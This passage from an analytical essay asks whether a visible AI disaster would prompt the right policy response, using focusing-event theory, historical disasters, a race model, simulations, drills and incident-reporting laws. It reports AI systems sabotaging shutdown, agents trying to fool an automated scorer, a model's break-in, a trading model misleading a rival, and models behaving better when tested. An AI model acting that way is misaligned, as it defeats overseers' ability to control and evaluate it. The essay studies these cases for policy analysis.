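No published poll seems to have asked people an identically worded question about the dangers of AI shortly before and shortly after July 2026. Without one, nobody can say how much the incident changed public opinion. Polls with different wording are a poor substitute, because someone who says they are "concerned" about AI may not agree that it "threatens humanity".

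Even if the polls asked identical questions, a change in the answers might not be due to the incident. If each poll surveyed about 1,000 people, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. AI was also in the news throughout 2026 for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, so concern might have risen between June and September anyway. A pollster who had asked the question every month since January could check whether opinion moved faster after 21 July than before. They could also ask whether people had heard of the incident, since those who had not could hardly have changed their minds because of it.

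## Would governments draw the right lesson from a disaster?

Many disasters, including deadly ones, lead to no lasting change. When governments do make large changes, their choices depend heavily on which proposals were ready and who was pushing for them, so they can respond strongly and still miss what the disaster showed.

### How a disaster changes policy

The best-known account of why governments act when they do comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, his 1984 book, describes three "streams" that run more or less independently. One is the problems competing for officials' attention. Another is proposals, which experts may have been refining for years. The third is politics, including the public mood, interest groups and which party holds power. A major change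 becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes soon, so it favours people who already have a proposal and are waiting to promote it.

A disaster mostly affects the first stream. It can make officials take a danger seriously, but they still need a workable proposal and enough votes. Kingdon called an event that draws attention in this way a focusing event, and used the term loosely. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, defined it more narrowly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or community. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one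 will get. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his definition to examine COVID-19.

The hypothetical market crash and power cut fit this definition well, since each would happen within minutes and everyone would hear about it at once. A man-made pandemic fits poorly because it would build up over weeks and spread across the world, and health officials would probably know about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 met only part of the definition for the same reasons, although it dominated Congress and the news.

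After a disaster, people compete over what it means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to widen or contain an issue after a focusing event (a sudden event that draws attention to a problem). If an AI controller cut off a hospital's power, for example, the utility would want the inquiry limited to one faulty setting, while campaigners would want it to cover AI in general.

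In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland later called the original theory mechanical and incomplete because it implied that events teach people about the "real" problem. Birkland now argues that a large event becomes a symbol to which people can attach whatever meaning suits their aims. Opponents of change can also delay a reform until the alarm fades and people pay more attention to what it would cost.

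### Do disasters usually move governments?

Some disasters have moved governments to act. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had failed for 14 years to agree on a law about cleaning up oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Birkland concludes that public outrage ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed airport security around the world.

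People who expect an AI disaster to have a similar effect can accept that a disaster isn't enough by itself and argue that AI law today resembles oil spill law in 1988. Proposals exist and many voters are sympathetic, but opponents can block a bill with little risk to themselves. A disaster would make blocking it much riskier.

A disaster also gives engineers a real failure to study. *Will there be warning shots?*, an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI, describes NASA's investigation of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA worked out the probable causes, and six of its seven later missions to land on the Moon succeeded. According to the article, AI companies probably couldn't learn as much, because they usually retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what went wrong inside it. OpenAI's July 2026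 incident is a partial counterexample, because investigators reconstructed the agents' reasons from transcripts and the company changed its training as a result.

However, famous reforms are easier to remember than disasters after which nothing changed. To avoid this problem, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examined 85 countries' ratings of their own progress on 22 measures for reducing the risk from floods, storms and other natural hazards. It compared each country's ratings for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters reported no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

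The damage countries suffered explained little about how much they improved. Chile and Japan, for example, are both rich and had suffered similar damage relative to their own past, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study and Japan reported almost none.

The study is limited because governments may rate themselves too favorably and four years is a short time in which to see reform. Floods and storms are familiar, so officials may learn less from another one than they would from the first serious AI disaster. Still, Nohrstedt and colleagues provide good evidence against the idea that enough damage will produce reform by itself.

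### Four cases

| Event | What was already in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A US nuclear regulator, and an international agency with voluntary standards | US reforms and a new industry safety body, but no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | A UN programme, a framework treaty and research on substitutes | The Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The same nuclear agency, with Soviet and Western members | Two treaties within five months |
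| COVID-19, 2020 | The World Health Organization and binding health regulations | Relief laws, rapid vaccines and a limited treaty in 2025 |

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. US regulators tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other countries studied the accident but saw no need for a treaty, since the damage had stayed within the US.

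The US then approved no new reactors until 2012. The accident was not the only cause, because orders for reactors had already been falling for several years.

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Soviet officials did not warn neighbouring countries, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency had members on both sides of the Cold War and a staff of nuclear experts and lawyers. It had recently published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and providing help afterwards. By the end of September, countries had agreed on treaties on both.

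Those treaties covered what countries should do after an accident, but did not require anyone to build safer reactors. Countries did not agree on a treaty about the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, so even the fastest response among the four cases left out the more important lesson for eight years.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. Governments nevertheless signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes and came to support international limits. The US Secretary of State, George Shultz, helped persuade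 an administration that generally disliked regulation to support them too. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the world has since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

COVID-19 did far more harm than the other three events, but governments did less to prevent a repeat. Between March and August 2020, the US Congress passed 11 laws in response, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws dealt with the effects of the pandemic and did little to prevent the next one, although their study ended too early to be conclusive. Countries took more than three years to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the US.

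If Anyone Builds It faults governments for having done little worldwide, as of August 2025, to restrict laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Some experts had warned about this research for years, and a laboratory accident remained a possible cause of COVID-19. The website describes the benefits of the research as negligible, but some virologists disagree, so a government that allowed it might have weighed the risk and reached a different conclusion.

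### How much can four cases prove?

A study of these cases, written for people who work on AI governance, found that a crisis is most likely to lead to an international agreement if a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready.

The cases support some of these conditions better than others. A relevant institution existed in all four, so that can't explain why only two led quickly to treaties. Harm crossed borders in both the pandemic and the Chernobyl disaster, but only Chernobyl led quickly to treaties. A clear cause can't be essential, because scientists were still working out whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole when countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

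The alignment of governments' interests matches the outcomes best, but this may be circular, because once governments sign a treaty it is easy to conclude that their interests must have aligned. To avoid this, someone would have to judge how well their interests aligned without knowing what they later agreed.

With so few cases, a pattern can also appear by chance. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of five irrelevant conditions was present in each case. Each condition would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, so the chance that at least one of the five would match is about 28%. The study's cases were not a random sample either. They are well documented and often mentioned in discussions of AI.

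Other cases fit the pattern less well. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan got the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, had a clear cause and fell under the same agency, but it led only to a voluntary action plan. This may be because the harm was mostly within Japan, or because the most obvious treaties already existed. Countries have also signed treaties without a disaster, including those on Antarctica and outer space.

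The study presents the five conditions as a rough guide, and they are still useful as a checklist. The IAEA clearly saved time in 1986, because hostile governments did not have to agree on who would host the talks or whose experts to trust. AI has no comparable body that both the US and China trust. After a serious AI accident, governments might spend the first year building one.

### Eight criteria for an AI warning shot

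The 2026 essay that makes surprise a condition for a warning shot lists eight criteria. The event has to be likely and early enough for governments to act. It has to be visceral, meaning that people feel its effects, and sudden, so that they don't get used to it. It must be unexpected, people must attribute it to AI, and it has to cause a backlash against further AI development. A suitable response must also be available, with influential people ready to argue for it.

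The table summarises the essay's views on pandemics and on cyberattacks that use AI. The last column is not from the essay, which lists a market crash as a possible warning shot but does not assess it.

| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Crash caused by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Plausible, though defenders have AI too | Plausible if agents place more trades |
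| Timely | Doubtful | No obvious obstacle | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes | Only if people lose savings or jobs |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | Not assessed | Not assessed | Yes for markets, less so for AI |

A pandemic would frighten people, but it might leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies carried on developing it. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped cause the pandemic. Even if they did, doctors would probably also be using AI to look for treatments, which would make it harder to turn the public against the technology.

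Attacks on infrastructure have a different weakness as warnings. People have heard about them for years, so a new one may seem like more of the same unless it does exceptional damage or AI plays a surprising part. According to the essay, most of the anger would probably lead to demands for better AI defences, or be directed at a foreign enemy if the attack were part of a wider conflict. With an accident like the hypothetical hospital power cut, there would at least be no foreign enemy to blame.

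A market crash would be sudden, and exchanges' records would quickly show which firms' agents had sold. But if prices recovered within the hour, most people would notice no effect. The crash would also hardly be a surprise after the 2010 flash crash and regulators' recent warnings. Anyone angry about it would probably blame banks and trading firms. Financial regulators could propose circuit breakers and kill switches, but these would not change how AI is developed.

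The criteria also reflect the essay's support for halting the development of more powerful general-purpose AI. If governments responded to a disaster by giving hospitals excellent generators but put no limits on AI, that response would fail the essay's test of backlash. Someone who thought generators were the right answer would call the same response a success.

The ozone hole suggests that some of the criteria may not be necessary either. It opened over several years above an almost uninhabited continent, and nobody could feel it, yet it helped produce one of the most successful environmental treaties.

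### The case against waiting

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to pin one's hopes on a warning shot. She objects partly on moral grounds, because people who work to prevent disasters shouldn't hope for one. She also makes the practical argument that an event warns only people who already understand what it would mean.

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One would blame a power cut and another a bad software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some might argue about whether doctors should have kept those patients alive.

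Elmore's positive example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Elmore knew enough about linguistics to be shocked that a computer could hold a conversation without anyone programming the rules of language into it, and within months left a job in another field to found PauseAI US. On this view, campaigners should explain the danger now, because the work will be useful even if no disaster comes and will help more people understand one that does.

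Others reply that people who expect sudden opportunities should prepare differently, for example by drafting laws and getting to know officials who could use them. Elmore mostly accepts this, but doubts such plans will work without a large group of people who are already convinced.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA also argues against waiting. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold could damage its seals, and analysts predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the defences at Fukushima. The AI incidents of summer 2026 were easy to dismiss because they did no serious harm. The article proposes that US officials and AI companies meet every week to work out what the latest incidents might mean taken together.

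Like Carlsmith, *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the most dangerous systems may give no warning. Any disaster that people survive will then probably involve a much weaker system, and governments could treat it as a problem specific to weak systems. This argument assumes that the most capable systems will be both hostile and patient, which sceptics dispute.

It is also unclear how campaigners should prepare the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. But people who worry about AI taking jobs may not connect a hospital power cut with a much larger danger.

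Preparation can mislead people too. If campaigners taught the public to see every AI accident as a step towards human extinction, a trading crash might provoke a strong response for a bad reason. People would need to learn what counts as evidence of loss of control and what doesn't.

### Could a warning shot speed up the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic, predicting that a warning shot alone will not slow a race to build very powerful AI and may speed it up. Its examples of such warning shots are a flash crash, a power cut to hospitals and a pathogen made with an open model.

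In the paper's model, two countries are racing to deploy the first very powerful AI system. Let V be the value of the system, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each country suffers a loss of D. The country that comes second gets a share S of the value if the system is safe. The expected payoffs are

first country = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second country = SπV − (1 − π)D

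The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because a catastrophe would hit both countries. When a country compares going first with coming second, the loss therefore cancels out. It prefers to go first once V exceeds

I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

This threshold doesn't depend on D, so it stays the same if a warning shot convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought.

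Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. It then has an extra reason to go first, which gets stronger as D rises, so the race could speed up. The table uses a cost of 10 and assumes the second country gets nothing.

| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Value at which deploying breaks even | Value at which it goes first if both systems are 80% safe | Value at which it goes first if the rival's is 75% safe |
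|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

If both systems are equally safe, each country will deploy a system worth 13, even though it expects to lose. If each distrusts the other and a warning shot doubles D, each will deploy a system worth nothing, just to stop the other from going first.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the race is already under way and that a country that waits is certain to see its rival deploy. Waiting therefore does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In a 2025 RAND model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead examine the choice countries face before the race begins. They find that stable cooperation is possible if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. In their model, a warning shot that raised D could help to prevent a race.

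A warning shot could also change people's estimates of π, the probability of safety, a possibility the paper's discussion of warning shots largely leaves out. If an accident lowered both countries' estimates from 80% to 40%, the threshold in the paper's formula would double from 12.5 to 25. This would delay deployment, but the threshold would still be far below the break-even value, which would be 175 with D at 100. So it matters whether governments conclude from an accident that a catastrophe would be terrible, which most of them probably accept already, or that they are less able to prevent one than they thought.

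The paper also allows for an exception, in which a warning shot changes the payoffs by leading governments to make developers liable for unsafe systems or to share the benefits of safe ones. If the second country received a 40% share, for example, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. People usually hope that a warning shot will produce new rules, but the model does not settle whether governments would adopt them.

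### Resilience or restraint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that governments should concentrate on resilience rather than on restraining AI development. They mean acting beforehand to make harm less likely when something goes wrong and to limit the damage when harm occurs. Some of their proposals, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever happens with AI.

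Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting access to capable AI models. Many organisations know how to build them, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep them out of the wrong hands. A policy that relies on those controls also fails badly if somebody steals or copies a model. If restrictions left only a few AI companies, many businesses would share the same weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s as an example of what can happen when everyone depends on the same product.

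*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, applies this argument to cyberattacks and bioweapons. A group that wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These measures work whether or not the group used AI. Automated tools have long been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download them, and defenders used them to fix their own systems.

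They also warn that governments have overreacted to new technology before. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

Governments can start building resilience before they know what caused a disaster. A hospital with reliable generators is safer whether its power fails because of an AI system with a bad objective, a hacker or a storm. The trading pauses that regulators introduced after the 2010 flash crash likewise don't depend on knowing why prices are moving.

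But governments are not good at building resilience after disasters. Nohrstedt and colleagues studied mostly resilience measures, and countries with worse disasters made no more progress on them than others. One explanation, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) still argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

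Resilience is also a weaker answer to loss of control, because a hostile AI system could look for a way around each new defence. A hospital generator, for example, can't adapt to stop someone from disabling it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superhuman system harder to control. They still recommend these proposals, cautiously, because they doubt such a system is coming. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that doubt and their claim that people could control advanced AI without first making sure it shared human goals.

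Supporters of restraint and supporters of resilience disagree largely about what kind of AI is coming, and a disaster might not resolve that. If a small group made a pathogen with an open model, supporters of restraint would blame the model's release, and supporters of resilience would blame the failure to screen the group's orders for biological materials. Both could be right, and a government could both restrict the release of such models and require screening.

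### Three wrong lessons

A government might fix only the sector where the disaster happened, because most regulators are responsible for a single industry. A financial regulator can order trading firms to install kill switches, but it has no power over the companies that train the firms' models. Sometimes a narrow fix is enough. If an exchange's badly written rules caused a crash, hospitals would have little to learn from it. But if AI agents from several firms all sold at once because they shared a model, a hospital using that model might have the same weakness, which trading pauses would not fix.

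To find out whether a fault is limited to one industry, investigators could ask whether it would remain if the same system did a different job. An objective that considers only cost would be dangerous in a hospital as well as on a power grid, and so would an approval step in which staff accept every recommendation within seconds.

Another mistake would be to blame only the attacker. A terrorist who releases a pathogen deserves blame, and the police should catch everyone involved, but this might do little to stop the next group. Suppose that 20 groups want to make a pathogen, and that help from an open model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. On average, one of them will succeed. Arresting one group lowers the average to 0.95, while somehow removing the model's help would lower it to 0.2. If the model didn't improve their chances, restricting it would achieve nothing. A government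 therefore has to find out how much the model helped before it can choose the better response.

Governments can also blame the wrong party for an attack. If Anyone Builds It recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some US officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. The website suggests that well-prepared politicians could likewise use even a minor AI disaster to ban superhuman AI. The example is also a reason for caution, because people who are prepared for a disaster can use it to advance their policies whether or not they are right.

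Finally, a government might respond by buying more AI for defence. If Anyone Builds It imagines AI companies arguing after a pandemic that they must quickly build a better system to prevent the next one. They could have a point, since AI can help to develop vaccines and find security flaws. But attackers' tools improve too. If defensive AI stopped 90% of cyberattacks while offensive AI made attacks ten times as common, the number of successful attacks would stay the same.

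Buying more AI is especially risky if an AI system caused the disaster by pursuing a bad objective. Suppose a utility's controller cuts power to a hospital that is missing from its list of critical sites, and the utility buys a second AI system to check the controller's decisions. If the second system uses the same list, it will approve the same cut, and staff may watch the controller less closely because they think the second system is checking it.

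## Can the same things be learned without the harm?

Governments could use simulations, drills, tests and reports of near misses to learn much of what they would learn from the three hypothetical disasters. These methods are less useful for finding out whether a very capable AI system would resist control, and they may persuade fewer people than a disaster would.

A 2026 essay argues that nobody needs to wait for a disaster, because AI threatens people in power too. Politicians could usually ignore other dangers until public anger forced them to act, since their own lives were not at stake. But an AI system that escaped control could kill everyone, perhaps without warning. According to the essay, politicians who understood this would treat the risk like a possible war with a rival power. Its main example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone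 had exploded one.

The example supports only half of the argument. Several governments took the atomic bomb seriously because of physicists' calculations, but they responded by trying to build one. A government that thought AI was equally dangerous might also try to develop it first.

One reply to the essay is that people's beliefs are largely emotional, so abstract predictions hardly change them but vivid events do. But the event may not have to be real. In October 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He later signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, although the film was at most one influence among many. A film about AI could frighten a president too, but it would show only what its writers imagined.

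### Simulated markets

A simulation can test whether AI traders make a market less stable, without risking anyone's savings. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each AI trader's behaviour into two parts. One part pushes the price towards what the asset is really worth. The rest might be a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. If these other reactions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out in a large crowd of traders, but if they are similar, they don't. For N traders,

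variance of the average reaction = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one trader's reactions and ρ is the average correlation between traders. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same however many there are.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance for a single model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would not cancel out however many models were added. The table applies their formula to larger groups.

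| Number of traders | Variance if traders were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

More capable models tended to behave more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If this is right, firms that buy from different suppliers could still have agents that make the same mistakes. But the comparison covered only seven models. They make 21 pairs, and because each model appears in six of them, the pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent measurements would be.

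Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

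The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so the experiment may partly measure how readily models follow bad instructions. In a real market, other investors would read different news and could profit by correcting the price. Even so, the result suggests that supervisors should find out where firms' agents get their information, as well as which models the firms use.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes another simulation, in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on an artificial social network. The program raised its profit by about 50% by learning to mislead a rival that traded on the mood of the posts. The survey found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. A simulation can therefore show how a crash might start, but not how many real agents would join in. To estimate that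 number, a regulator could have firms run their actual agents on the same invented crisis and compare the orders.

The Bank of England has taken some steps towards testing how AI could worsen a market crash. In April it rejected lawmakers' claim that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering AI-caused turmoil as one option for its next exercise covering the whole financial system, but had not decided.

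The Bank's confirmed exercises mainly cover cyberattacks and interrupted services. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes a 2027 test of how firms would restore services after an incident involving advanced AI, and a December 2026 exercise on how financial authorities would handle several such incidents at once. A firm could pass the 2027 test and still have an agent that sells too fast. The simulated market that BIS is building with the Bank is closer to the pension fund scenario.

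### Drills for the power grid

North American power companies rehearse a crisis every two years in an exercise called GridEx. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. They spent two days testing their emergency plans. A tabletop exercise followed, in which people talked through their decisions without operating any equipment.

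More than 15,000 people took part in the 2023 exercise, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Daily Energy Insider reports that the recommendations from the exercise included keeping voice and data links working in a crisis and improving coordination between government and industry. Both would help in the hypothetical power cut to hospitals, whatever its cause.

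But the 2025 scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state, as the training organisation SANS explains, so everyone was looking for an attacker. In the hypothetical power cut, the controller's screen would show a balanced grid and no fault. A drill could reproduce this by having a controller disconnect a hospital without raising an alarm. Organisers could then measure how long staff took to notice and check whether they could reconnect the line by hand.

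This would test the staff rather than the AI. To learn what a particular controller would do, engineers would have to run it in a simulated grid, including through emergencies its designers had not thought of.

### Outbreak exercises and test orders

Officials have also rehearsed man-made pandemics. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus. The fictional outbreak killed about 270 million people, and the players learned that it was an attack only long after the virus had spread. The organisers recommended a United Nations system for investigating outbreaks of unknown origin.

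A pandemic exercise can reveal confusion about who is in charge, but its organisers choose the death toll. It can't show whether terrorists could make the virus in the scenario or whether AI would help them, which are questions for uplift trials.

Governments can also ignore what an exercise finds. Between January and August 2019, the US health department and 12 states rehearsed an influenza pandemic. A draft report that October described weaknesses, including participants' confusion about which agency should lead. COVID-19 reached the US about three months later, before the government had corrected most of them.

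Placing test orders with companies that make synthetic DNA provides harder evidence. These companies are supposed to check what customers order and who they are. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. The researchers found this weakness in screening without anyone having to exploit it.

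A supplier could reply that the customers were legitimate researchers, so the result doesn't prove that it would have served a terrorist. A piece of DNA is also not a working virus. But test orders are cheap, and a government could repeat them every year to see whether screening had improved.

Improving each company's screening may not be enough. Suppose each of 38 suppliers has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order. Someone who tried them all would still have about a 98% chance of getting past at least one, unless the suppliers that refused the order warned the rest.

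### Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour

Researchers can put an AI system in an artificial situation to see whether it will do something dangerous. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven.

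People often object that such results are contrived, and here the objection led to a useful experiment. Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the instructions might have been unclear about whether finishing the problems mattered more than allowing the shutdown. When they told o3 that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. This suggests that o3 sabotaged the shutdown to finish its task rather than to survive.

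That is still relevant to a power grid, where an operator in a hurry might give a controller conflicting instructions. Nobody could repeat a real blackout with one sentence of the instructions changed to see whether the controller would behave differently.

The objection is stronger when researchers try many situations and report only the most alarming result. Suppose a fairly safe model would misbehave in 1% of artificial situations. Researchers who tried 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. Even if a dangerous model were certain to misbehave at least once, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.05. Researchers should therefore publish how many situations they tried and how often the model misbehaved.

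A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so a test that finds no problems is less reassuring than it looks. Demonstrations can still influence sceptics. In the 2023 forecasting study, most of the sceptics said they would be more worried if METR found that a model had dangerous abilities.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation is the standard model for learning from near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

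In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Because people choose whether to send reports, the reports can't show how common a mistake is, but they can reveal a danger nobody had considered.

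AI companies have a similar problem. The people who investigated OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not know what some of their colleagues had noticed in May. If a warning can fail to reach the right people within one company, it is even less likely to reach other companies.

However, a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, while an AI company may have to search thousands of transcripts to find a near miss. Public databases can't fill this gap, because they rely on what is already public. For example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news reports. One entry covers Breeden's June speech on trading agents, which was about a possible crash rather than a near miss. The monitor includes it because such agents could plausibly cause significant harm (OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026)).

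### What the law requires companies to report

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some AI companies to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours |
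| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as safety in the electricity supply | Usually 15 days |

A voluntary EU code sets more precise reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which is similar to the aviation approach.

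SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", and only one could require a company to report a near miss. That one is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other three require harm. Two are loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, if either injures or kills someone. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage. The deception clause might have covered OpenAI's July 2026 incident, but a lawyer could argue that agents trying to fool an automated scorer were not deceiving their developer. New York's law has nearly identical text.

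None of these laws would require the pension fund to report that its trading agent had crashed a market. The fund uses an AI model but did not develop it, and SB 53 does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading. The model's developer might have to report a crash under the EU's other rules, but the fund may be the only one that knows which model its agent used.

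Financial firms in the EU have a separate duty to report major computer failures. If an agent sold too fast because doing so raised its score, that might not count as a failure, since its software would be working as designed. As Breeden said in June, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

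A grid operator would have no duty under the California or New York laws either. If its controller was built on a large company's model, that company would probably not have to report a few deaths caused by a badly chosen objective, because nobody would have lost control of the model.

EU law is more likely to cover the power cut. If the controller counted as a safety component and a patient died or suffered serious harm, the grid operator would have to inform the provider and the authorities. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until as late as December 2027. And if the backup generators started and everyone survived, the power cut would be a near miss, which the law probably wouldn't cover.

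US utilities must already report emergency load shedding of 100 MW or more to the Department of Energy. The controller in the earlier example cut only 50 MW, so this rule would not require the utility to report it.

An anonymous group using an open model won't report itself. The model's developer might have to report an outbreak under any of the three laws, but only if it learned that its model had helped, and it might never find out. A developer that had trained its model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations would have no duty under SB 53. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a DNA supplier or a group member's relative who became suspicious could file a report.

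The deadlines in these laws matter less than how quickly a company notices what its AI has done. A 72-hour limit would not have made Anthropic notice its model's January 2026 break-in any sooner, because the 72 hours start only when the company learns of the incident.

### Deciding the response in advance

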